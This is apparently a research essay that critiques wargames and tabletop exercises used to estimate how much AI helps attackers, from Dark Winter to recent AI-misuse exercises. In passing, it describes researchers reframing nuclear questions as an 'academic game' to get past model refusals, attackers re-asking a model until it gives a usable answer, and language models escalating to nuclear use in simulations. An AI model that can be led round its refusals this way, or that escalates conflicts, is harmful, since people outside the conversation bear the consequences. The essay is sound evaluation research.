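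Organisers also assign the goal. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that wargames push players towards action more strongly than real life does. As with the museum teams, an assigned goal hides any effect AI has on how many people attempt an attack, so uplift looks too small. Assigning the method can make uplift look too large, because real attackers who get stuck may switch to something simpler, and help with a method they would have abandoned adds less to the danger than the scores imply.

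Finally, players can rarely give up. Suppose that plans written without AI would succeed 3% of the time and plans written with it 4%, so the exercise measures an uplift of one percentage point. If 60% of real attackers without AI gave up before finishing a plan, but only 30% of those with AI did, their chances of success would be 1.2% and 2.8%, and the true uplift would be 1.6 points. If half gave up with or without AI, the true uplift would be only 0.5 points. Requiring every team to finish therefore understates uplift if AI keeps enough people going, and overstates it if AI has no effect on persistence.

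### Which attackers are missing?

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The students in the invented museum exercise are fairly well educated but have no experience of theft. They work in newly formed teams for one day, with no budget or equipment. They are a poor match for someone with little schooling and an even poorer match for a gang that has worked together for years.

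A scenario can supply some of these attributes. The organisers can tell a team that it has $1 million and a well-equipped workshop, and an adjudicator can let it spend the money. The organisers cannot give the team ten years of laboratory experience or the trust between members of an established group. They can recruit people who already have some of this, as RAND did when it used teams with different backgrounds. But exercises that rely on volunteers are likely to leave out state programmes, experienced criminal organisations, insiders and people who prepare for months. These omissions matter for current AI models. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

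Time matters partly because a patient attacker can keep asking. Suppose an AI model gives a usable answer to a difficult question 5% of the time. If the tries are independent and the attacker can recognise a usable answer, the chance of getting at least one is 23% after five tries and more than 99% after 100. A one-day exercise could therefore show almost no uplift from a model that would help a patient attacker a great deal.

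Companies rarely describe the attacker precisely enough for anyone to tell whether an exercise had the right players. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026. Magic's policy gave one of the most specific descriptions, a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million for computing. Other policies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" with little explanation. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker.

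### Can language models replace human players?

Researchers can instruct a language model to play anyone, including a terrorist, and run hundreds of games in a few hours. This solves the recruitment problem only if the model behaves like the person it represents, which researchers still need to check.

In an early test, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The models and the experts separately played the same crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions. For 16 of the actions, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it took them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not closer to the experts.

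The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues told them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, but even these extreme descriptions made no significant difference to the results. When the models wrote out the players' discussions, the players agreed with one another to a degree the researchers called "farcical". All three models are now well out of date, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better. Anyone who wants a model to play a lone extremist in one game and a criminal gang in the next would need to show that it plays them differently.

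More recent work has focused on why models escalate conflicts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. No model gave in or withdrew in any of the 21 games, although surrender was an option. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Adding a time limit alone could therefore change the result of an exercise with model players.

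Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games. They blame the training data, because published writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. A similar imbalance could affect a model playing a terrorist, since more has probably been written about people who carry out attacks than about people who quietly give up.

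League and Dawson suspect the design of the games is responsible. In their game, two nuclear powers had a border dispute and the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They do not claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. If they are right, though, assigning an attacker's goal may distort the behaviour of models as well as people.

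Another possible cause is that abstract games hide the moral costs of violence. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) attributes this hypothesis to Emery, who proposed it in 2021 for computer-assisted wargames. These explanations are compatible, and a controlled experiment could test several of them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. It also cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. That finding matches an experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which gave nine models the same history of a fictional conflict and varied only the language. The experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer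 when asked directly about nuclear use. Researchers who want a model to play a terrorist may face the same problem, and wording that avoids a refusal may also change how the model plays.

Models do not always escalate. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), 93% of the paths in a simulated Cuban Missile Crisis ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. But the models' training data describes that crisis at length, so they may have repeated the known ending. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board. Green could exclude people who recognised a conflict, but researchers cannot easily find a famous conflict that a language model has not encountered.

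Running more games does not remove such biases, because every run of a model shares them. League and Dawson recommend comparing several models and checking their play against human games and historical cases. But there are few historical cases of terrorist attacks planned with AI.

Estimating uplift also requires a comparison with an attacker who has no AI, and a language model cannot play that attacker convincingly because it uses its own knowledge in the role. If researchers told it to act like someone who knows no biology, they would be measuring how well it imitates ignorance. Model players are more relevant when the attacker hands decisions to an AI agent, because the agent's choices are then part of what researchers want to study. League and Dawson make a similar case for studying AI decisions in war. Where people still make the decisions, Panda and Reddie prefer to use language models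 to write scenarios, answer players' questions and analyse transcripts.

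## What did the smallpox and pandemic exercises show, and what did they assume?

In the best-known exercises about biological attacks, officials respond to an attack that the organisers have decided succeeded, and nobody plays the attacker. Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, was one of these. Perla and McGrady thought it greatly overstated how easily smallpox spreads. Its script is public, so readers can separate what the organisers put in from what the players contributed. Later exercises dealt with pandemics, and COVID-19 provided a rare check on their findings.

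### Dark Winter

Four US organisations ran the smallpox exercise Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. They were the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security and an institute in Oklahoma City that works on preventing terrorism. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) reports that the 12 players, all current or former senior officials or military leaders, portrayed the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Two of the organisers, Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, played officials who briefed the council.

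The *Dark Winter* script (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) sets three council meetings in December 2002. At the first, the players learn smallpox has appeared in Oklahoma City while Iraqi troops are gathering near Kuwait. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine, enough for about one in 24 Americans. The players can reserve most of the vaccine for people who have been near a patient, vaccinate whole cities, or send some to every state as well. By the second meeting, hospitals are turning people away and the governor of Texas has closed the border with Oklahoma. At the third, the vaccine has run out and new doses are at least four weeks away.

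| Date in the scenario | Smallpox cases | Deaths | Vaccine doses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected | None reported | 12 million |
| 15 December | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million |
| 22 December | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000 | None |
| 6 February (projected) | 3 million | 1 million | – |

O'Toole and colleagues report that the players' decisions affected later events in the scenario where possible. But the organisers supplied much of the social collapse. The players learned from news summaries and memos that a riot at a vaccination site had killed two people, that many hospital staff had stayed at home, and that attackers had shot three teenagers they took to be Middle Eastern. Dark Winter can therefore show only how 12 experienced people reacted to reports of a riot, and it provides no evidence that Americans would riot over vaccine.

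O'Toole and colleagues drew their lessons from what the players said and did, and from the players' later testimony and interviews. They concluded that leaders did not know what a biological attack would be like or what their options were, and would depend on medical and public health experts. They also concluded that a vaccine shortage would leave leaders few choices, that federal and state priorities could conflict, and that an epidemic would be hard to end without the public's trust and cooperation.

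The lesson about unfamiliarity has the most direct support. O'Toole later told the Senate that one player, John White, needed a good part of the exercise to understand the questions, and that this made him tentative in his decisions. This evidence does not depend on whether the scripted epidemic was plausible.

Other findings were already in the organisers' materials. According to a memo to the attorney general, the health secretary could issue rules on quarantine but had never done so. If the memo was accurate, this was a real gap in the law. The exercise usefully brought it to the attention of powerful people but did not discover it, because the organisers knew about it beforehand.

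### Ten new infections per case

At the first meeting, the players read on a briefing slide that one smallpox patient had historically infected 13 to 20 others. The projection at the third meeting used a lower figure. It multiplied cases by ten with each round of infection, so the total rose from 3,000 to 3 million in three rounds. The organisers noted that the numbers were "highly speculative".

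Most published estimates were lower. In 1999 the National Academies had reported that a patient seldom infected as many as five others. A few months after Dark Winter, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues assumed that each patient would infect three, in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (2001). The British researchers Gani and Leach estimated four to six in a modern population. But they also thought the figure could reach 10 to 12 at the start of an outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*. They attributed other researchers' estimates of 10 to 20 to atypical outbreaks.

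The choice matters because the rate compounds. If each case infects ten others, one case leads to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cases in the third generation. If each infects three, it leads to 27. The assumption changes the result 37-fold before any player acts. The table applies the same arithmetic to Dark Winter's first 3,000 cases. Its last column gives the share of new infections a response would have to prevent to stop the epidemic growing. This share is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case infects.

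| New infections per case (R) | Third generation, from one case | Three generations after Dark Winter's first 3,000 cases | Share of infections to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 81,000 | 67% |
| 5 | 125 | 375,000 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 million | 90% |

More detailed models are just as sensitive to the assumed transmission rate. Meltzer and colleagues calculated what would happen if ten people caught smallpox and nobody intervened. After 90 days there would be 214 cases if each patient infected 1.5 others, and 4,478, about 21 times as many, if each infected three.

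A high rate also makes the players look less competent. Meltzer and colleagues found that, at three infections per case, quarantine alone could stop the disease if health workers isolated at least half of the people with obvious symptoms each day. A council facing a rate of ten could make the same decisions and fail. An observer might then conclude that the government's plans were hopeless, even though they might have worked against the disease that most researchers described.

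A single smallpox patient could plausibly infect ten people. Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* describes a man who fell ill in a German hospital in 1970. Nineteen other people then caught the disease, including someone who had only walked briefly into the lobby. In Poland in 1963, 99 others fell ill before the authorities recognised the first case as smallpox. Barrett (2006) writes in *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* that the exercise's organisers took many of their premises from an outbreak in Yugoslavia, but objects that they left out its social conditions. Most of the people affected were Kosovan Albanians in marginalised communities with relatively little public health provision, which made the outbreak harder to control.

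J. Michael Lane, who once ran the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Scientific American that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became infectious only when symptoms appeared, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. He called the assumption that nobody would isolate them effectively "totally unrealistic". Gani and Leach's work is a reasonable defence of the organisers' projection for the first generation of cases, when doctors might not recognise the disease, but a much weaker one for later generations. By the second meeting in the script, schools had closed nationwide and every doctor knew to look for smallpox, yet the projection still multiplied cases by ten with each generation.

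### The attacker's missing difficulties

Milton Leitenberg, a specialist on biological weapons, criticised such exercises more broadly in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), which listed eight US and international exercises held between 1998 and 2005. Four used plague and four used smallpox, and most involved an airborne release. Both pathogens are hard to obtain and work with, and Leitenberg argued that no known terrorist group could carry out such an attack. The organisers' scenarios stated that the terrorists already had the material. They did not need to explain how, because their purpose was to give responders an attack to respond to.

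Dark Winter's script gives two conflicting accounts of how hard a smallpox attack would be. A slide at the first meeting says that anyone who had the virus would face "no major technical problems" in producing and spreading it. A memo at the second meeting says the work would far exceed the abilities of any known terrorist organisation, and attributes the attack to a state or a state-supported group. Only the attorney general and the director of the FBI received the memo, so a player who saw only the slide could have left with a badly mistaken idea of who might mount such an attack.

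Leitenberg's main example was Atlantic Storm, which O'Toole's team, by then at the University of Pittsburgh, ran with partners in January 2005. Twelve players, most of them playing presidents and prime ministers, responded to smallpox attacks on six cities in Europe, Turkey and the United States. This time the organisers used much lower rates of spread, with three new infections per case in the first generation and one for every four cases in the second. Leitenberg called this a major correction. But in the scenario, a small al-Qaida splinter group had done work that he considered beyond its abilities.

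The scenario gave the group several trained scientists and a former Soviet weapons expert. According to Leitenberg, the real al-Qaida had one member with an undergraduate biology degree, who was arrested in 2001. Leitenberg asked the former director of a Western biological defence laboratory how long experienced microbiologists who had never worked with viruses would need to grow the smallpox virus. The former director estimated five years, and said a less competent group would need ten years or might never succeed. The players did not hear the scenario's assumptions about how the group had prepared its attack, so they could not object to them.

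O'Toole and Randall Larsen, another of the designers, replied by citing Project BACUS, a US Defense Department experiment from the late 1990s. O'Toole said that about four people, only one with any training in biology, had made a harmless stand-in for anthrax using equipment bought online. Leitenberg disputed nearly every part of this. By his account, the team had eight to ten members, many with graduate degrees, and four or five experienced weapons specialists checked their work, even the decimal points in their calculations. The Defense Department wanted to know whether such a production site would give off detectable signs, so it made sure the team succeeded. The team also worked with bacteria, while Atlantic Storm involved a virus.

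If Leitenberg's account is right, BACUS shows that a well-chosen team with expert supervision could do one part of an easier task. It is weak evidence of what terrorists could manage alone. Gerald Epstein gave a better answer to Leitenberg. He told Congress in 2005 that defences take years to build and that the relevant skills were spreading, so the terrorists of that time were the wrong standard. Leitenberg replied that Epstein's word "inevitably" could mean a very long time. Neither a response exercise nor a study of al-Qaida in 2001 could establish how long.

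Designers can also say that they were testing the response, not predicting an attack. O'Toole and colleagues describe Dark Winter this way, as an examination of the challenges that leaders would face if an attack occurred. The defence works for that purpose, because an exercise can be useful for testing a response even if it doesn't explain how the attack came about. Leitenberg's detailed objections to Atlantic Storm do not concern what happened after the release.

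But the designers did not always keep to this purpose in public. In October 2001 O'Toole told senators that the scenario "illuminates how a large epidemic would actually unfold", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002). After Atlantic Storm, O'Toole told the press, "This is not science fiction." The exercises could not support these claims about the world. Misuse uplift is how much, if at all, AI helps an attacker overcome the difficulties of an attack, so an AI scenario that stipulates a successful attack leaves it out.

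### From the exercise to the vaccination programme

In December 2002 President Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme that was compulsory for about half a million military personnel and voluntary for health workers and emergency staff. The plan was to vaccinate about 10.5 million people in phases, but only around 40,000 civilians took part.

There is good evidence that Dark Winter reached the people who made such decisions. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes it as a teaching tool that advocates of biological defence developed to convince officials that the threat was serious. Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, reports that Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for a briefing. Senators watched a presentation of the exercise at a hearing that October, while anthrax letters were still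 disrupting their offices. Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said at the hearing that he had discussed with President Bush the idea of vaccinating the whole population. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to Dark Winter several times, according to Scientific American.

Scientific American also says that the vaccination plan was partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models, but it does not cite a document showing how officials used them. The claim that Dark Winter caused or enlarged the programme is an inference. The government had other reasons to act, including the September attacks, the anthrax letters and a fear that Iraq had kept samples of the virus. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that Dark Winter helped shape how senior officials imagined an attack.

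That could have greatly affected the decision, because the vaccine occasionally kills. Suppose that vaccinating everyone would cause 300 deaths, roughly one per million people, and would prevent every death in an attack. If an attack would kill a million people, as in Dark Winter's projection, mass vaccination saves lives on average when the chance of an attack is above 0.03%. With three infections per case and the same death rate, the last generation of cases in the projection would cause about 27,000 deaths, and the chance would have to be above 1.1%. Someone who thought the chance was 0.5% would therefore favour mass vaccination under Dark Winter's assumption and oppose it if each case caused three infections.

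### Clade X and the move to pandemics

By 2018 the Johns Hopkins centre, now called the Center for Health Security, was using an invented disease. In Clade X, a one-day exercise in Washington that May, current and former US officials responded to an engineered virus that a fictional extremist group had released. Without a vaccine, the projected death toll reached 900 million.

Using an invented virus avoids disputes over historical data, but it also leaves critics with no past outbreaks against which to check the organisers' assumptions. Critics could compare Dark Winter's transmission rate of ten with smallpox outbreaks in Germany, Poland and Yugoslavia, but they had nothing similar for Clade X. The death toll in such an exercise only reflects the organisers' choices about how deadly and contagious the virus is. Clade X's recommendations depend less on those choices. One was that the United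 States should learn to produce vaccines against new diseases within months instead of years, which would also be valuable in a natural pandemic. Drug companies did this in 2020, but they built on years of earlier research, and there is no sign that Clade X made the difference.

### COVID-19 as a check

Three exercises shortly before COVID-19 dealt with natural pandemics. Exercise Cygnus took place in the United Kingdom in October 2016, with more than 950 participants from national and local government, the health service and other bodies. The US health department ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019 with other federal agencies and 12 states. Both exercises simulated an influenza pandemic. The Center for Health Security held Event 201 in New York in October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Its scenario involved an invented coronavirus that spread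 from pigs to people.

Public Health England's report on Cygnus concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. More specifically, it found that local officials doubted social care could cope with the health service's plan to free hospital beds by moving patients there. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes, many without a test for the virus, and care homes suffered very high death rates. The exercise had found a real weakness in social care, but it had not identified the danger that discharged patients would carry the infection with them.

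In Crimson Contagion, federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, and states had trouble requesting supplies. The exercise also showed that the country could not manufacture enough protective equipment. All of these problems recurred in 2020. In Rubel's terms, the exercise simulated the influenza but involved real agencies, forms and supply contracts.

Some warnings of this kind are easy to get right, because equipment shortages and confused lines of authority would appear in almost any severe pandemic, and a report that lists dozens of weaknesses will usually include some that turn up later. The exercises' omissions are therefore as informative as their findings, and many resulted from the choice of disease. Countries already had tests, antiviral drugs and a way to make vaccines for influenza. Cygnus also began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when it was too late to contain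 it. British officials therefore practised coping with a large number of sick people, but not mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a national lockdown.

The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Exercise Alice, a much smaller British exercise also held in 2016, supports that criticism. It used Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus disease, and participants raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that would become urgent four years later. The exercise exposed different gaps in the same health system because the organisers had picked a different disease.

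Event 201's organisers chose a coronavirus for their scenario two months before the first known cases of COVID-19. They also had people with mild symptoms spread it, and they predicted trouble with misinformation and international supplies. But their scenario killed 65 million people in 18 months, while the World Health Organization estimates that the real pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. They also told players that no vaccine would be available in the first year, whereas regulators authorised several before the end of 2020. In January 2020 the centre said that the exercise had not been a prediction. That was accurate, and neither the resemblance to COVID-19 nor the wrong death toll should affect how we judge the centre's other scenarios.

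The exercises also did little good when no one fixed the gaps they found. The Cygnus report listed 22 lessons, and by June 2020 the government had completed its work on only eight. Officials had put some of the rest aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Draft legislation prepared after Cygnus did help the government write the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. The US health department had even less time to act on its exercise, Crimson Contagion. It finished a draft report in October 2019, three months before the first confirmed American case, and most people learned of the exercise only when the *New York Times* obtained the draft in March 2020.

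## What have AI misuse exercises with officials and experts shown?

Most exercises about AI misuse have kept the design of Dark Winter and added an AI system that helped cause the disaster. These exercises have produced useful information about what officials would argue over in a crisis, but almost none about how much AI would help an attacker. Players in a pilot workshop reported in November 2026 were asked that question, and they decided that the AI they were considering would hinder them.

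### An engineered pandemic in Munich

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants from government, industry and research. They included the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, the founder of an AI safety organisation, and Gerald Epstein, who 20 years earlier had answered Leitenberg's criticisms of bioterrorism exercises.

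In the scenario, an unusual enterovirus appears in several cities of an invented country in July 2026. By the second of three stages, investigators have traced it to an extremist group and confirmed that the group used biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data. The group also had money, trained virologists and a sham start-up through which it bought supplies. By August 2027, more than 850 million people have caught the virus and 60 million have died.

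The organisers calculated the death toll with an epidemic model. They based the rate of spread, 2.4 new infections per case, on real enterovirus outbreaks. They chose other numbers themselves, including the assumption that 10% of infected people would need a ventilator to survive. If they had chosen 1%, the same number of infections could have killed at most about 8.6 million people. The model begins after the virus has reached countries around the world, so it does not represent the attackers' work or the help they got from AI, and the death toll would have been the same if the group had stolen the virus from a laboratory.

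In the last stage, the players acted as an international commission and assessed six ways to prevent the misuse of design tools. The organisers asked them how effective and feasible each measure would be, and how much it would hold back useful science.

| Measure | Players' assessment |
|---|---|
| Managed access, which limits powerful tools to approved users | Moderately to highly effective, feasible and the most promising |
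| Incentives, such as research grants that require biosecurity precautions | Supported, especially at national level |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness, medium feasibility; one player said current versions "aren't very good" |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but doubtful against determined attackers |
| Legal penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided |
| Controls on the data used to train the tools | Low feasibility; most players would reject them or explore them only in limited cases |

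Severance and colleagues give these assessments without vote counts, so "most" could mean eight players or 13. They also report that several participants praised the DNA synthesis industry's voluntary screening as a model. Two of the 14 participants worked for Twist Bioscience, a company in that industry, but the paper does not attribute comments to individuals, so readers cannot tell whether those two were among the ones who praised it.

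The players argued against data controls because much of the relevant data is already in public databases, which is easy to check outside the scenario. Their confidence in managed access is harder to justify. Managed access depends on telling legitimate users from impostors, and the scenario's attackers had already fooled their suppliers by posing as a company. Nobody played the attackers, so nobody tried to get a sham company through the checks.

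The organisers could have given the players opposing interests. An earlier simulation by FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, put participants in pairs and assigned them roles whose interests they had to represent. NTI does not appear to have repeated its AI exercise in Munich in 2026, where its events included a roundtable on modernising the Biological Weapons Convention and a lunch about nuclear and space security.

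### The circularity problem

The first finding from Munich was that the fictional pandemic is "plausible". O'Prey and Teran's online summary of *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* goes further. Its key takeaway is that harmful use of these AI tools is "a plausible near-term risk". But the organisers had told the players that attackers used AI tools and succeeded. An exercise that starts from this assumption cannot provide evidence for it, because the players would have received the same briefing whether design tools are essential to such an attack, slightly helpful or useless.

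NTI could reply that the finding comes from the players' expertise rather than the script, since people who work on pathogens were free to object. Some did, arguing that attackers would still need equipment, materials and practical skill that AI could not supply. The players broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could currently make such a virus with AI tools. They also compared the fictional group with al-Qaida and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons programmes failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities intervened.

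This reply is reasonable, but it means the finding is an expert opinion that NTI happened to collect at an exercise. NTI could have collected the same opinion with a questionnaire, recording each person's answer before anyone heard the others. It could also have surveyed virologists who had not just watched a fictional news report about the attack.

Even if the scenario is plausible, the uplift would still be unknown. Suppose a group like the one in the scenario had a 2.5% chance of success with AI. The uplift would be 0.5 percentage points if its chance without AI were 2%, but 2.4 points if that chance were 0.1%. The scenario would be equally plausible either way, because the group's chance with AI is the same. To tell the two cases apart, the players would have had to consider what the same virologists, with the same money and the same sham company, could have done without design tools.

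The discussion did produce ideas that researchers could test. One participant suggested that AI would help non-state groups mostly with attack, because they lack expertise, and states mostly with defence, because they already have expertise. If that is right, an uplift trial should find larger gains among people with less training. The exercise is a sensible source for this hypothesis, but the only support it provides is the participant's reasoning.

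### What RAND's players disagreed about

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants consider what the US government should do after a crisis involving advanced AI. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task.) *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift. The 119 participants were senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. They had to accept that an AI-generated virus had escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, and that several states and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons.

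Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in a companion *Infinite Potential* report on another scenario. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. The players often act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. An expert briefs them on the crisis and they discuss what to recommend. They then receive a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later use the notes to identify the judgements on which the players' recommendations depended and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

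In the Viral Uplift runs, Shenk and colleagues found that recommendations turned on four questions:

- Is AI a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer"?
- Is it better to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them?
- At what point should the United States escalate, and what would deter an adversary?
- How much scientific and commercial progress is it worth giving up for security?

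The first question is how large the misuse uplift is. The organisers told the players that AI had generated the virus, but the players still had to guess how much difference AI made to the overall threat. They disagreed, and the exercise could not settle the disagreement. It did show that an estimate of uplift would affect what officials recommend, which is a good reason to fund better estimates.

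The value of restricting AI models depends on how much AI raises the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic would be 1% without AI. Perfect restrictions would remove a sixth of the risk if AI raises that chance to 1.2%, and four fifths if AI raises it to 5%. An early-warning system that halved the deaths from any pandemic would halve the expected harm in both cases. Officials who don't know the uplift therefore have a good reason to start with early warning.

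RAND's players made biological surveillance and early warning their highest priority. They may have reasoned this way, but a simpler explanation is that they had just heard that a virus was spreading around the world and naturally wished someone had noticed it sooner. If the scenario had opened with the arrest of a would-be attacker, the same players might have put intelligence first. RAND could test this by giving different groups different openings.

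The players talked in groups, so RAND has ten discussions rather than 119 independent opinions. Repetition across the groups makes it more likely that the four questions would come up again with new players, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the premise, because every group received the same premise.

The players may also differ from the people who would manage a real crisis. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and the other 17 were current or former government officials. One run had a single government participant and nine junior analysts. Green's experiments give some reason to think that seniority matters less than organisers expect, but his players bargained over issues such as nurses' pay. In a crisis exercise, a junior analyst may not know which agency has the legal power to close a port.

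### Gaps, disagreements and decisions to prepare

The companion exercise shows the strengths of this format. Its scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States, and in the first half the organisers did not tell the players who was responsible. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for Chinese military action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan, while those who suspected an AI agent acting on its own wanted to work closely with China to stop it spreading. The government could hardly do both, so the players asked for a faster way to identify an attacker and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Officials would face the same problem after an ordinary cyberattack by an unknown state, so this finding would be useful even if no AI agent ever attacked anyone.

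The players also thought the government would struggle to shut down particular robots, vehicles or control systems without shutting down everything, and that it would need help from the companies that built them. These are only the players' beliefs, but an official can check them by asking the relevant agencies and companies, which is much easier than checking how likely a terrorist is to succeed. The players in Munich similarly argued that the World Health Organization and the Biological Weapons Convention lack the expertise to deal with fast-changing AI tools. Someone could test that claim by counting the relevant staff.

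Some of the most practical results are lists of decisions to think through before an emergency. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, players argued about what to tell the public. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment the country needed. The players did not agree, and the exercise gave no evidence about which side was right. It did show that a government without a prepared answer could lose time on the question during an attack. Players in all four runs also wanted an established channel for talking to China about a rogue AI system.

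### Lawmakers against an AI opponent

Unlike the Munich and RAND exercises, a July 2026 exercise for members of the US Congress had an opponent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which co-organised Dark Winter, said in *Opening Remarks* (2026) that the exercise would examine what might happen if China obtained "Mythos-level" AI. Mythos is an Anthropic model known for finding software vulnerabilities. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, the players included Republican representatives Michael McCaul, Michael Guest and Eli Crane and Democratic representative Shri Thanedar. Reporters had to leave before play began.

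CSIS's *Red Kraken* pitted lawmakers against an AI agent of the same name that played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. The exercise assumed that China had surrounded Taiwan in the summer of 2027 and was preparing cyberattacks on American transport. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, five traditional, such as ports and railways, and five related to AI, such as logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The lawmakers spread their tokens widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and later moved to logistics software that the lawmakers had left undefended.

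The scoring rule may explain much of this result. In a hypothetical game where each side has 20 tokens, a defender who puts two on each of ten targets loses four targets to an attacker who puts five on each of those four. Any opponent who understood the rule could do this, with or without advanced AI. CSIS also concluded that the agent mimicked Beijing effectively, and noted that its moves resembled past Chinese operations. Since the agent had learned from those operations, some resemblance was likely even if the agent is a poor guide to what China would do in 2027.

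CSIS did not report a second game in which China lacked Mythos-level AI, so the outcome does not show how much such AI would add. The exercise does support the narrower finding that lawmakers protected major transport hubs but overlooked the commercial software those hubs depend on. Officials could check whether their real plans do the same. McCaul drew a larger lesson, calling for "a decisive American lead in the AI race" in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). That may be good policy, but the game did not test it, because the organisers did not vary which country was ahead.

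### Attackers who turned the AI down

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that left open how useful AI would be to the attackers. The researchers, mostly from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and a biosecurity centre at Texas A&M University, wanted to try out "violet teaming", which combines looking for ways to attack a technology with finding ways to make it safe and useful. The players included virologists, computational biologists, government staff and terrorism experts. They worked in groups of four or five, and the organisers tried to put every kind of expertise in each group.

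The groups played three roles, each for about an hour. First, as advisers to the US defence department, they proposed AI capabilities that would improve biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and the environment for signs of disease. Then, as a well-resourced group that wanted to cause harm with a biological agent, they had to decide whether to invest in acquiring the capability they had just proposed. To justify the investment, they had to describe specific ways it would improve their plan. Finally, as government managers, they looked for ways to introduce the capability safely.

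When playing the attackers, the groups found that the AI was not particularly useful for designing a harmful agent. Trying to use it made their plans less efficient and more complicated than the alternatives. They thought someone was more likely to tamper with the surveillance system, for instance to create false alarms that would distract officials or destroy their trust in it. As a simple safeguard, one group suggested telephoning the laboratory before acting on an important result.

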